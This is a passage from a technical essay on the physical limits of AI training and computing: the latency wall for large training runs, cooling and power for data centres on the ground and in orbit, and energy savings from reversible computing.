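where B is the number of tokens in a batch, T the length of the run, L the number of layers and t the least time per step. Because of the square, doubling the run to six months raises the limit fourfold, and shortening each step tenfold raises it a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold reduction may be the most that anything like present technology allows, since a step would then last only several times as long as one access to a chip's main memory. The square also magnifies errors, so they warn that the estimate could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

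Training on more text per weight lowers the limit on the size of a run, because the run needs more batches for the same amount of computing. With 200 tokens per weight instead of 20, the limit falls tenfold, to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Training on less text per weight raises the limit but produces a worse model for the same amount of computing.

### Where extra chips start to sit idle

Efficiency drops long before the limit is reached. Adding chips gives each one a smaller piece of every multiplication, which requires more data movement per calculation. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with d rows each takes about 2d³ FLOP but only 3d² reads and writes, so halving d cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data movement only fourfold. With enough chips, each one spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

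Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this with a program that searches for the fastest way to divide each run among the chips. They looked for the run size at which utilisation (the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity in use) fell below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain. For H100s, it was 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The older A100 had a higher limit, 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because its memory and links are faster relative to its arithmetic. The next table gives their results for improved versions of the H100 when every token uses all of the model's weights. NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between nearby chips, normally joins groups of eight in these simulations.

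| Hardware | Run at which utilisation starts to fall |
|---|---|
| H100s as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink speeds between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Neither improvement helps much alone. Nvidia has since improved links by joining 72 chips with NVLink in its newer racks. The simulation also ignores chip failures, which would lower the figures somewhat.

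Developers can go beyond this first threshold if they accept waste, because adding chips still shortens the run, though by less each time. At the latency wall, extra chips no longer shorten it.

### Larger batches and shallower models

Both thresholds depend heavily on how large batches can get. In the baseline simulation, the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of the run's total computation. The number of layers grows at a similar rate, so the two effects roughly cancel.

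Later evidence points to faster growth in the critical batch size. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that it is about 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of tokens in the whole run. According to Epoch AI, using this rule in the model raises the point at which utilisation starts to fall from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At the 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens of the latency-wall run, the rule would allow batches of about 550 million tokens, nearly 140 times the assumed size. An even steeper rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would raise that point to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rule rather optimistic.

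Newer papers support the general pattern. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes it as the standard finding that critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of training tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used Zhang and colleagues' rule to choose batch sizes for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, with a 20 per cent safety margin.

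*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The lowest achievable error barely changed across these batch sizes, so even the largest batch was below the critical size. Zhang and colleagues' rule predicts a critical size of only about 900,000 tokens for that run. Different training methods may therefore allow larger batches than the rule predicts.

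Together, these results suggest that 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is too low as a general threshold. They are weaker evidence about the latency wall, because a run at the wall would use more than 50,000 times as many tokens as the largest of these experiments.

Developers could also build models with fewer, wider layers. Chips can share the work within a layer, so widening layers adds no serial steps. Halving the number of layers raises the latency wall fourfold. The assumption that larger models need more layers comes from the models in the Chinchilla study, which did not test whether other shapes would perform as well. Epoch AI thinks larger batches are a more plausible way past the wall, partly because there is so little research on how much performance suffers when models are made shallower.

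### How close present clusters are

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five each year. If that pace has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a twentieth of the original threshold at which utilisation starts to fall. At that rate, runs would reach the threshold about four years after the 2024 estimate and the latency wall after about nine. Epoch AI itself gave "around 3 years" for the threshold.

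The size of the largest data centres gives a second estimate. Colossus 2, a site in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. In three months, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent of its peak speed, the whole site could perform

(1.475 × 10⁶) × (2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ s) ≈ 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is nearly half the threshold, but a single run would probably get only part of it because Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have also used the site. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, one site could reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027, still a thousandth of the way to the latency wall.

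### Training across distant sites

A signal takes 0.5 microseconds to cross 100 metres of fibre and 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres. How much this delay slows training depends on how often the signal has to make the trip. The table adds these delays to the assumptions behind the latency wall but leaves out the time to transfer the data.

| Added fibre delay | Least time per batch | Largest three-month run |
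|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 ms | 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 100 m at each of the 400 steps | 3.8 ms | 2.0 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 1,000 km once per batch | 8.6 ms | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 1,000 km at each of the 400 steps | 2.0 s | 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Engineers can therefore spread a run across distant sites if each site holds a complete copy of the model. Each copy processes a share of the batch, and the sites exchange only their corrections, once per batch. In a run like Llama 3.1's, where a batch takes 1.5 seconds, an extra 5 milliseconds of delay would lengthen each batch by about 0.3 per cent. Exchanges between layers happen hundreds of times per batch, so they have to stay within a building. Sites could communicate even less by taking several steps on their own before averaging their weights, but this changes the training procedure, so the latency-wall calculation leaves it out.

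The amount of data matters more than the distance. A model with 15 trillion weights, about the size a 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP run would produce, has 30 terabytes of corrections per batch at two bytes per weight. A link carrying 4 petabits (4 × 10¹⁵ bits) a second would need 60 milliseconds to send them, 12 times the fibre delay over 1,000 kilometres. Epoch AI expects links of 4 to 20 petabits a second to be feasible by 2030 and thinks they would support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

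Microsoft is building such a network. It has linked its Fairwater data centre near Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, about 1,100 kilometres away in a straight line, so that both can work on the same training job. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a Microsoft article, explains that the company needs several regions because no single place offers enough land and power. In it, Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, says that all the chips have to update the model at the same time, so one slow part leaves the rest idle. The article also says that data crosses the network at nearly the speed of light, but signals in fibre are slower and need at least 5.5 milliseconds for the trip.

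Amazon has taken a similar approach. Albergotti (2025) reports in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that the company's Project Rainier runs Anthropic's models on a million of Amazon's own chips across three states.

### Did Microsoft stack its racks to shorten cables?

Both Fairwater sites have two floors of computers instead of one. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) explains that the distance between racks in an ordinary hall adds delay, so the company also connects racks to those above and below them. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) states that the purpose of the second floor is "to minimize cable lengths" and calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck".

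The saving in travel time is small, however. Splitting a square hall 280 metres wide into two stacked floors, each 200 metres wide, shortens the longest straight run along a wall by 80 metres, or 0.4 microseconds of fibre. That is about 4 per cent of the 9 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow per step. Chips, switches and software account for most of the rest, so improving them could shorten the delay far more than a smaller building could. Microsoft also lists bandwidth, reliability and cost among the advantages of shorter cables. Very fast links work only over limited distances, so a compact building lets engineers connect more chips directly.

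### Power and cooling on the ground

In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computers at Colossus 2 could draw about 946 megawatts. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in early November, kept that figure and ranked the site second, behind the 1,037-megawatt site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's newest count puts Colossus 2 first again, at 1,246 megawatts. The order is uncertain because Epoch AI expects about one estimate in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 per cent to a site's power.

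Liquid cooling lets engineers fit this much power into far less space. At Fairwater, cold liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips, and each rack of up to 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. A typical rack takes up about 1.45 cubic metres, which gives nearly 100 watts per litre, about the same as in the cubes used earlier to show how heat flux grows with size. To remove the heat from one rack while warming by 10 degrees, water has to flow at 3.3 litres a second. Air warming by the same amount would have to flow at about 12 cubic metres a second, or 9 metres per second through the whole front of the rack.

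Denser racks also shorten the cables. If air cooling limited each rack to a quarter of the power, the same chips would need four times as many racks and a hall twice as wide. At Fairwater's density, all the computers of Colossus 2 would fit into about 8,900 racks. Packed together without gaps, these would form a cube 24 metres wide, with a heat flux of about 38 watts per square centimetre through its surface. Pumping about 30 cubic metres of water through the cube each second would keep it cool. Real sites are much larger because they need room for pipes, cables and people, and space outside to release the heat.

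Data centres on Earth usually release their heat into the air, which one in orbit could not do. In Wisconsin, Microsoft pipes the hot water to rows of coolers with 172 fans, each 6 metres across, and then reuses it. Colossus 2 has rows of chillers and large fans outside its buildings. Removing 1,246 megawatts of heat would mean warming about 100,000 cubic metres of air by 10 degrees every second.

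The New Carlisle site has no external cooling equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, and presumably relies on outside air. Since a site this large can apparently be cooled without liquid, liquid cooling is mainly a way to pack chips closer together, which shortens delays and saves space.

### What physics forbids and what grids and budgets limit

A run at the latency wall would need an average of 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s for three months. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, which is realistic for AI chips in 2026, it would draw 2.9 terawatts, about six times the average power generated in the United States. Chips 200 times more efficient, which Ho and colleagues think conventional designs could reach, would need about 14 gigawatts. At Forethought's ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, the run would need about 100 kilowatts, less than one of Microsoft's racks draws today.

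The physical delay limit is also far beyond present hardware. If each step took only the 0.5 microseconds that light needs to cross 100 metres of fibre, the latency wall would rise about 320-fold, to 7 × 10³³ FLOP. Physics sets a minimum time for each step, which limits how fast any machine could train a model in sequence, but the wall at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP reflects present chips and training methods.

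Power supplies will probably limit training first. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow by 2030, for runs lasting between two and nine months:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1 to 5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several US sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Supply of AI chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
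| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency wall | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030 and would need about 6 gigawatts. The largest site it now expects, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, so a run that large would probably have to use several sites or take longer.

Cost may limit the largest training runs before power does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP, one-twentieth the size of a run at the latency wall, would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices for H100s.

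Companies can get more electricity if they pay for it and plan ahead. Epoch AI estimated that new gas or solar plants would take three to five years to build and that power infrastructure would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips. The largest proposed campuses are multi-gigawatt projects that would generate their own power off the grid, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Permits also affect where companies generate power. The gas turbines for Colossus 2 are just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests the owner may have put them there to get approval faster.

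## A data centre in orbit: getting rid of heat by radiation alone

A data centre in orbit could run on almost constant sunlight without a grid connection, but it would have no surrounding air or water to absorb its heat. Boiling water and venting the steam would work only until the water ran out, and a one-megawatt computer would boil off about 38 tonnes a day. To stay cool for years, a spacecraft has to radiate its heat away as infrared light. Pumped liquid can carry the heat from the chips to the outer surfaces that radiate it.

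### How large the radiator has to be

Every warm surface radiates, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴.

P is the radiated power, A the surface area, T the temperature in kelvin and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, compares the surface with a perfect radiator, and a good coating reaches about 0.9. At 300 kelvin, each square metre of such a surface radiates

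0.9 × (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) × 300⁴ ≈ 413 watts.

A flat panel radiates from both sides, so it sheds 827 watts per square metre of panel. One megawatt needs about 1,210 square metres, a square 35 metres wide. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, quotes almost the same area, 13,000 square feet. A chip that releases 100 watts per square centimetre needs a radiating surface about 2,400 times its own area, counting both sides of the panel.

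The heat a panel radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a slightly hotter panel can be much smaller. The last column accounts for the heat the panel absorbs from the Earth.

| Panel temperature | Heat shed per m² of panel | Panel for 1 MW | Panel for 1 MW with one side facing the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 W | 1,210 m² | 1,540 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,530 W | 650 m² | 740 m² |
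| 400 K (127 °C) | 2,610 W | 380 m² | 410 m² |

The Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square metre, and a panel facing it from 650 kilometres up absorbs about 180 watts per square metre. Sunlight is much stronger, at 1,361 watts per square metre. A black panel facing the Sun would absorb more heat than its two sides together could radiate at 300 kelvin, so engineers turn radiators edge-on to the Sun or give them white coatings that reflect most of the light.

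Hotter panels need hotter chips, because heat flows from the chip to the panel only if the chip is warmer. Hotter transistors leak more current, so they use more power for the same work. They also wear out sooner, and memory loses its stored charge faster.

A heat pump could keep the chips cool and the radiator hot, but even a perfect one would use 333 kilowatts to lift a megawatt of heat from 300 to 400 kelvin. The radiator would shrink from 1,210 to 510 square metres. But if solar panels supply 270 watts per square metre, the pump would need about 1,200 square metres of extra panels, so the satellite would end up larger.

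Combining the solar panel, the computer and the radiator avoids carrying heat far. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* takes this approach, with computing units half a metre apart exchanging 800 gigabits a second over copper wire. In the extreme case, a flat black sheet faces the Sun, turns some of the light into electricity and uses it on the spot to compute. All the absorbed sunlight ends up as heat, which radiates from both sides, so the sheet settles at about 331 kelvin (58 °C), or slightly more with heat from the Earth. Its temperature doesn't depend on its size, because the heat it absorbs and the heat it radiates both grow in proportion to its area. A megawatt computer built this way would cover about 3,700 square metres, and light would cross it in 0.2 microseconds.

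### Why the satellites have to fly close together

Most current proposals use many satellites instead of one huge structure that robots or astronauts would have to assemble in space. The best-documented design is Google's Project Suncatcher. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes satellites that carry Google's AI chips, called TPUs, in an orbit that follows the line between day and night. A solar panel in that orbit gets nearly continuous sunshine and up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground at middle latitudes.

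One proposed design is a group of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, 650 kilometres above the Earth. Neighbours are about 100 to 200 metres apart. Each satellite follows a slightly different orbit, so the group changes shape twice on every trip around the Earth, but it needs little fuel to stay together.

The satellites fly this close partly because a laser beam spreads. At long range, doubling the distance spreads the beam over four times the area, so the receiver catches a quarter of the light. With a 5-watt laser and telescopes 10 centimetres wide, a satellite 5,000 kilometres away receives at most 1.6 microwatts. At 300 kilometres it receives about 280 times as much, or 440 microwatts. A fast data-centre receiver needs about 240 microwatts to handle 24 colours at once, which together carry 9.6 terabits a second. Commercial laser links between satellites carry at most a tenth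 of a terabit a second.

At very short range, the beams are narrow enough to run side by side. The same 10-centimetre opening could hold four beams at a range of 1.25 kilometres, or sixteen at 320 metres. So far, the researchers have sent 0.8 terabits a second in each direction across a short gap on a laboratory bench.

Delay is the other reason. The table compares the satellite spacing in Suncatcher with that in SpaceX's much larger plan. The SpaceX spacings follow from a sample layout in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American satellite regulator. The last column assumes Google's laser and telescopes in every row.

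| Link | Distance | One-way delay | Light received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suncatcher neighbours | 100 to 200 m | 0.3 to 0.7 microseconds | most of the beam |
| Across the Suncatcher group | 2 km | 7 microseconds | most of the beam |
| SpaceX, 11,131 satellites in one ring | 4 km | 13 microseconds | most of the beam |
| SpaceX, 333 satellites in one ring | 130 km | 450 microseconds | 2 milliwatts |
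| Longest Starlink laser link | 5,400 km | 18,000 microseconds | 1.4 microwatts |

Neighbouring satellites in either SpaceX ring are close enough for fast links by Google's calculation, but signal delay would still limit how they could work together. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed 9 microseconds for each serial step in training a large model. Adding a 13-microsecond hop to every step would more than double its length, and adding a 450-microsecond hop would make it about 50 times as long. Satellites that far apart could still train a model together by exchanging corrections only once per batch, as distant sites on the ground can.

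Signals take longer to cross a formation of satellites as it grows. In Google's Suncatcher design the satellites lie in a plane, so their number rises with the square of the radius. A gigawatt of computing would take about 5,700 satellites of 175 kilowatts each. At Suncatcher's spacing they would form a group 17 kilometres across, which light takes 56 microseconds to cross. Arranging them in a ball would make the group more compact, but the inner satellites would then radiate much of their heat at their neighbours. The researchers warn that any denser arrangement must account for this blocked heat.

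*Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. Satellites flying separately would handle computing for nearby users, while those in close formation would act as data centres.

### Testing chips for radiation

Outside the atmosphere, fast particles from the Sun and deep space damage chips and flip stored bits. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested a TPU in a proton beam. They expect a chip in the planned orbit, behind shielding equivalent to a centimetre of aluminium, to receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rad, and radiation caused no permanent failure up to 15,000 rad.

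Temporary errors are harder to avoid. The chip made about one undetected mistake per 17 rad of radiation, or nine a year in orbit. At one answer a second, that is about one mistake in 3 million answers, which the researchers consider probably acceptable. Training is more exposed because a mistake on one chip can spread to the whole model. With 16,000 chips, as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, an undetected mistake would occur about every four minutes. The researchers leave the effect on training to further study.

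### What has flown so far

In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one H100 chip. Starcloud reports that it ran a version of Google's Gemini model and trained nanoGPT, a very small language model, in orbit. This is good evidence that a modern AI chip can work in space, but little evidence about cooling a data centre there, because an H100 uses at most 700 watts and needs less than one square metre of radiator at 300 kelvin.

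Starcloud planned a second satellite for October 2026, with several processors and what Trend Hunter's *Starcloud Raises $170m for Its Starcloud-2 Satellite* describes as the largest deployable radiator on any private satellite. Its third design would supply 200 kilowatts and weigh three tonnes. (The Next Web attributes the 200 kilowatts to the second satellite.)

Google's first experimental Suncatcher satellite launched on a SpaceX rocket in October 2026, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google had earlier announced plans to launch two prototypes, built with the satellite company Planet, by early 2027. The Suncatcher study proposes heat pipes and radiators but gives no radiator area, and it lists cooling among the problems for future missions to solve.

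### SpaceX's million satellites

SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million computing satellites. The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November. SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, has promised a first launch in the last quarter of 2027 and a larger rollout in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*. The satellites would send data to each other by laser and reach the ground through SpaceX's Starlink network, with radio only as a backup.

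Each satellite would supply its computers with 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak, according to Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*. The outlet calculates that this could power about 70 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, roughly one rack. A million satellites would draw 175 gigawatts, about three times the average power used by all data centres on Earth in 2025.

New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* gives the radiator area as 110 square metres. Liquid would circulate through double-sided panels held edge-on to the Sun. If that area counts each panel once and the emissivity is 0.9, the average temperature of the panels follows from the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

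T = (175,000 W ÷ (2 × 110 m² × 0.9 × σ))^¼ ≈ 353 K, or 80 °C.

At 250 kilowatts they would reach 113 °C, and the chips would be even hotter. The average looks feasible, though it is far warmer than the coolant in data centres on the ground. The peak would probably have to be brief, unless the satellite has a larger radiating surface than the published figure.

A rack in each satellite would keep the most frequent exchanges on board. Seventy-two chips with even the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory could hold 5.8 terabytes, enough for a model with several trillion weights at one byte each. One satellite could therefore generate text for many users without waiting for data from other satellites. Training the largest models would need thousands of satellites working together.

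The approval also requires SpaceX to submit a final plan for limiting debris before it launches any of the satellites above 600 kilometres, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions*. In the company's sample layout, every satellite flies above 686 kilometres, so the requirement would cover all of them.

### Radiator mass and launch cost

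Critics often point to the weight of existing radiators. Those on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding a megawatt would take 77 tonnes of them. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* argues that light carbon-fibre panels with special coatings could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 3 and 6 tonnes. Nobody has yet deployed such a radiator at the size a data centre needs.

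If Starcloud's 200-kilowatt design used radiators like the space station's, the cooling system alone would weigh 15 tonnes, five times the planned weight of the whole satellite. By Forethought's figures, it would weigh 0.6 to 1.2 tonnes, which could fit within the planned weight.

Launch prices would have to fall as well. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that at today's price of about $3,600 per kilogram, launching a satellite with the weight and power of a recent Starlink costs $14,700 per kilowatt for each year of its five-year life. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost $810. American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity, so launch could eventually cost about as much as power does on the ground. This comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellites, which need their own power and cooling systems.

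The researchers think a launch price of $200 per kilogram is plausible by about 2035. SpaceX's prices have fallen by around 20 per cent with each doubling of the total mass launched. To reach $200 at that rate, the company would have to launch another 370,000 tonnes, which would take about 180 flights a year for ten years with Starship, its largest rocket. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* puts the launch cost for each AI chip at about $74,000 on the current Falcon 9 rocket and $1,600 at SpaceX's long-term target for Starship.

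SpaceX itself warned investors before its stock-market listing in June 2026 that orbital computing relies on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable.

### Repair and replacement

A technician can swap a failed chip in minutes on the ground, but in orbit the simplest solution is to launch spare chips, which add weight, and leave the broken ones in place. Rick Ward, founder of the orbital computing startup OrbitsEdge, told Saxena that launch is a one-time cost and that hardware with few moving parts can run for decades.

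Even if the hardware lasts that long, it may not be worth running. If chip efficiency doubles every two years, chips made five years later would do nearly six times as much computing with the same solar panels and radiators. The operator of a data centre on the ground can install them in the existing building, but the operator of one in orbit has to launch them, probably with a new satellite.

Even if every radiator worked as planned, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 satellites a year, about 550 a day, to replace a million every five years. If each satellite weighed three tonnes, like Starcloud's 200-kilowatt design, and each Starship carried 200 tonnes, they would fill eight Starships a day, about 16 times the launch rate in Google's price forecast. SpaceX told the FCC that Starship will eventually be able to carry millions of tonnes to orbit each year, which would be more than enough.

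## A reversible computer that saves energy by running slowly

A data centre in orbit has to radiate away all the energy its chips use, so chips that released less heat would need a smaller radiator. A reversible computer avoids the Landauer limit by not discarding information, but it saves energy only if it runs slowly.

### Compute, copy and undo

Ordinary addition discards information. Earley points out that a sum of 6 could have come from 2 and 4 or from 1 and 5. If the computer also keeps the first number, the addition becomes reversible, because when the sum is 6 and the first number is 2, the second must have been 4.

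The extra numbers soon pile up, and Landauer thought they would eventually fill the computer's memory and force it to erase them. In 1973 Charles Bennett, who also worked at IBM, found a way to clear them without erasing anything. The computer runs the program and keeps every intermediate result. It then copies the answer into blank memory and runs the program backwards, which removes the intermediate results one by one.

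The Toffoli gate flips a third bit if the first two are both 1 and otherwise changes nothing. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, so it discards no information. A computer can use this gate to check whether three input bits, a, b and c, are all 1. It uses two working bits, w and v, and an answer bit, all starting at 0. The table shows what happens when all three inputs are 1.

| Step | w | v | Answer |
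|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Flip w if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Flip v if w and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Copy: flip the answer if v is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Repeat step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Repeat step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The working bits w and v end at 0 whatever the inputs were. Clearing them has no minimum energy because a, b and c still determine their contents. Two ordinary AND gates that kept only the answer would discard about 2.5 bits on average and release at least 7 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The reversible version avoids this minimum but takes five operations instead of two.

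A long program would need a lot of memory for its intermediate results. Bennett later reduced the memory needed by saving the computer's state only at certain checkpoints and undoing some of them as the program ran. Suppose a program has 1,024 equal segments. If the computer treats them as 32 groups of 32, it takes about four times as many steps as the original program and stores at most 63 checkpoints at once. If it repeatedly divides the program in half instead, it stores at most 11 checkpoints but takes 58 times as many steps.

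### Why a slower computer wastes less

Undoing a computation also lets a chip recover electrical energy. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing such circuits, explains that charge can return to the power supply only along a conducting path, and that no such path exists until the circuit undoes the computation that put the charge there.

The charge also has to move slowly. An ordinary chip connects a wire to the full supply voltage at once, which turns ½CV² into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually, so the difference that drives the current stays small. If the charge CV flows steadily through a resistance R over a time t, the current is CV/t and the heat is

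(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × (RC/t).

Taking twice as long therefore halves the heat. Charging a millimetre of chip wire abruptly to 0.65 volts loses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. If RC is 10 picoseconds, charging the wire over a nanosecond loses a fiftieth of that, and charging it over 10 nanoseconds loses a five-hundredth. Cutting the loss to the Landauer limit would take about 0.3 milliseconds, more than 500,000 clock cycles of an H100. In practice, transistors leak current throughout the operation, so below a certain speed the energy per operation rises again.

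If each operation's energy is proportional to speed, power is proportional to the square of speed. A mind running at a tenth of its normal speed on such hardware would use a hundredth of the power. A hundred of these slow minds could run on the power of one fast mind and together do ten times as much thinking, but they would need a hundred times as much hardware. Reversible computing therefore helps least with the fast minds considered earlier.

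### Erasing a bit in a limited time

Even a reversible computer has to erase some bits. When the memory is a particle in a fluid, like the bead in the Lyon experiment, drag makes faster erasures release more heat. Pushing the particle a distance d in time τ releases heat of kT × d²/(Dτ), where D measures how quickly the particle wanders on its own. On average, only half of all erasures have to move the particle, which halves this amount. The total is then approximately

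heat per erasure = kT × (ln 2 + w/τ),

where w = d²/(2D) is roughly the time the particle would take to wander that distance unaided. For the bead, the fitted value was 8.15 seconds.

A reversible step needs only the second part of this energy. The next table compares the energy of the two kinds of step in multiples of the Landauer limit, assuming that both move the particle half the time.

| Duration of the step | Erasing the bit | Moving it reversibly |
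|---|---|---|
| w | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 w | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| 100 w | 1.01 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 w | 1.001 | 0.0014 |

At high speed, the energy used by an erasure and by a reversible step differs by less than a factor of two. As the computer slows down, the reversible step keeps using less energy, while the energy used by the erasure soon levels off.

### How total speed grows with size

Cooling limits an irreversible computer's total rate in proportion to its surface area. If each operation releases a fixed heat e, the machine can perform at most

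total rate = φA ÷ e

operations a second, where A is its surface area and φ the greatest heat flux that its cooling can handle.

In a reversible computer, the heat per unit of volume is c × r², where r is the number of operations per second in that volume and c depends on the hardware. For a machine of volume V, the total heat must satisfy c × r² × V = φA. Solving for r and multiplying by V gives

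total rate = r × V = √(φAV ÷ c).

The rate is therefore proportional to √(AV) for a reversible machine and to A for an irreversible one. The computer scientist Michael Frank had found this rule earlier. Earley strengthened Frank's result by showing that, under fairly general assumptions, no quantum or classical computer at a normal temperature can do better.

The following table shows what happens when a machine that already runs at its cooling limit becomes 1,000 times longer on each side.

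| | Irreversible | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 10⁹ times more | 10⁹ times more |
| Total heat | 10⁶ times more | 10⁶ times more |
| Total rate | 10⁶ times higher | 10^7.5 (32 million) times higher |
| Speed of each part | 10³ (1,000) times slower | 10^1.5 (32) times slower |
| Steps per part while a signal crosses | the same | 32 times more |

The reversible machine does 32 times as much work for the same heat. Signals between distant parts take 1,000 times as long, but the parts run only 32 times slower, so they go through more steps while waiting for each signal. The extra capacity would be most useful for tasks that divide into separate pieces.

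The size at which a reversible computer overtakes an irreversible one depends on the hardware. Earley imagines a ball of molecular computers, each 10 nanometres wide, which step forwards and backwards at random. A chemical fuel makes forward steps slightly more likely, and the bias, b, is the probability of a forward step minus that of a backward step. With a bias of 0.01, each computer takes on average 505 steps forwards and 495 backwards out of every 1,000, for a net gain of 10. Each net step releases about 2b × kT, or 0.02 kT, which is a thirty-fifth of the Landauer limit.

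The next table extends Earley's example, a ball with a radius of one metre that loses 500 watts per square metre. The last column gives the most operations the same cooling would allow if each operation erased one bit at the Landauer limit for 300 kelvin.

| Radius | Attempted steps per molecule per second | Net steps per second | Limit if each step erases a bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
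| 1 m | 1 million | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 km | 1 | 5.6 × 10³¹ | 2.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 1 km | 1 million | 5.6 × 10³⁴ | 2.2 × 10³⁰ |

The small ball gains nothing from being reversible if its molecules are slow. Reversibility would give a clear advantage with faster molecules or a larger ball, as long as the molecules worked independently.

### Why a computer cannot run fast without heat

Removing friction would not be enough to escape this trade-off. The computer scientists Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed a computer made of billiard balls that collide on a frictionless table, which in principle needs no power once the balls are moving. But Bennett calculated that the changing gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Correcting these errors would mean discarding information, which releases heat.

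Quantum systems isolated from their surroundings can do better, because their energy losses can fall exponentially as they switch more slowly. Earley cites Pidaparthi and Lent, who calculated that contact with warm surroundings restores the usual trade-off, except perhaps in a narrow range of conditions.

### Errors and fresh memory

Random heat motion and radioactive decay can damage a computer from within. This damage grows with the machine's volume, so above a certain size, the heat from repairs would use up all its cooling capacity.

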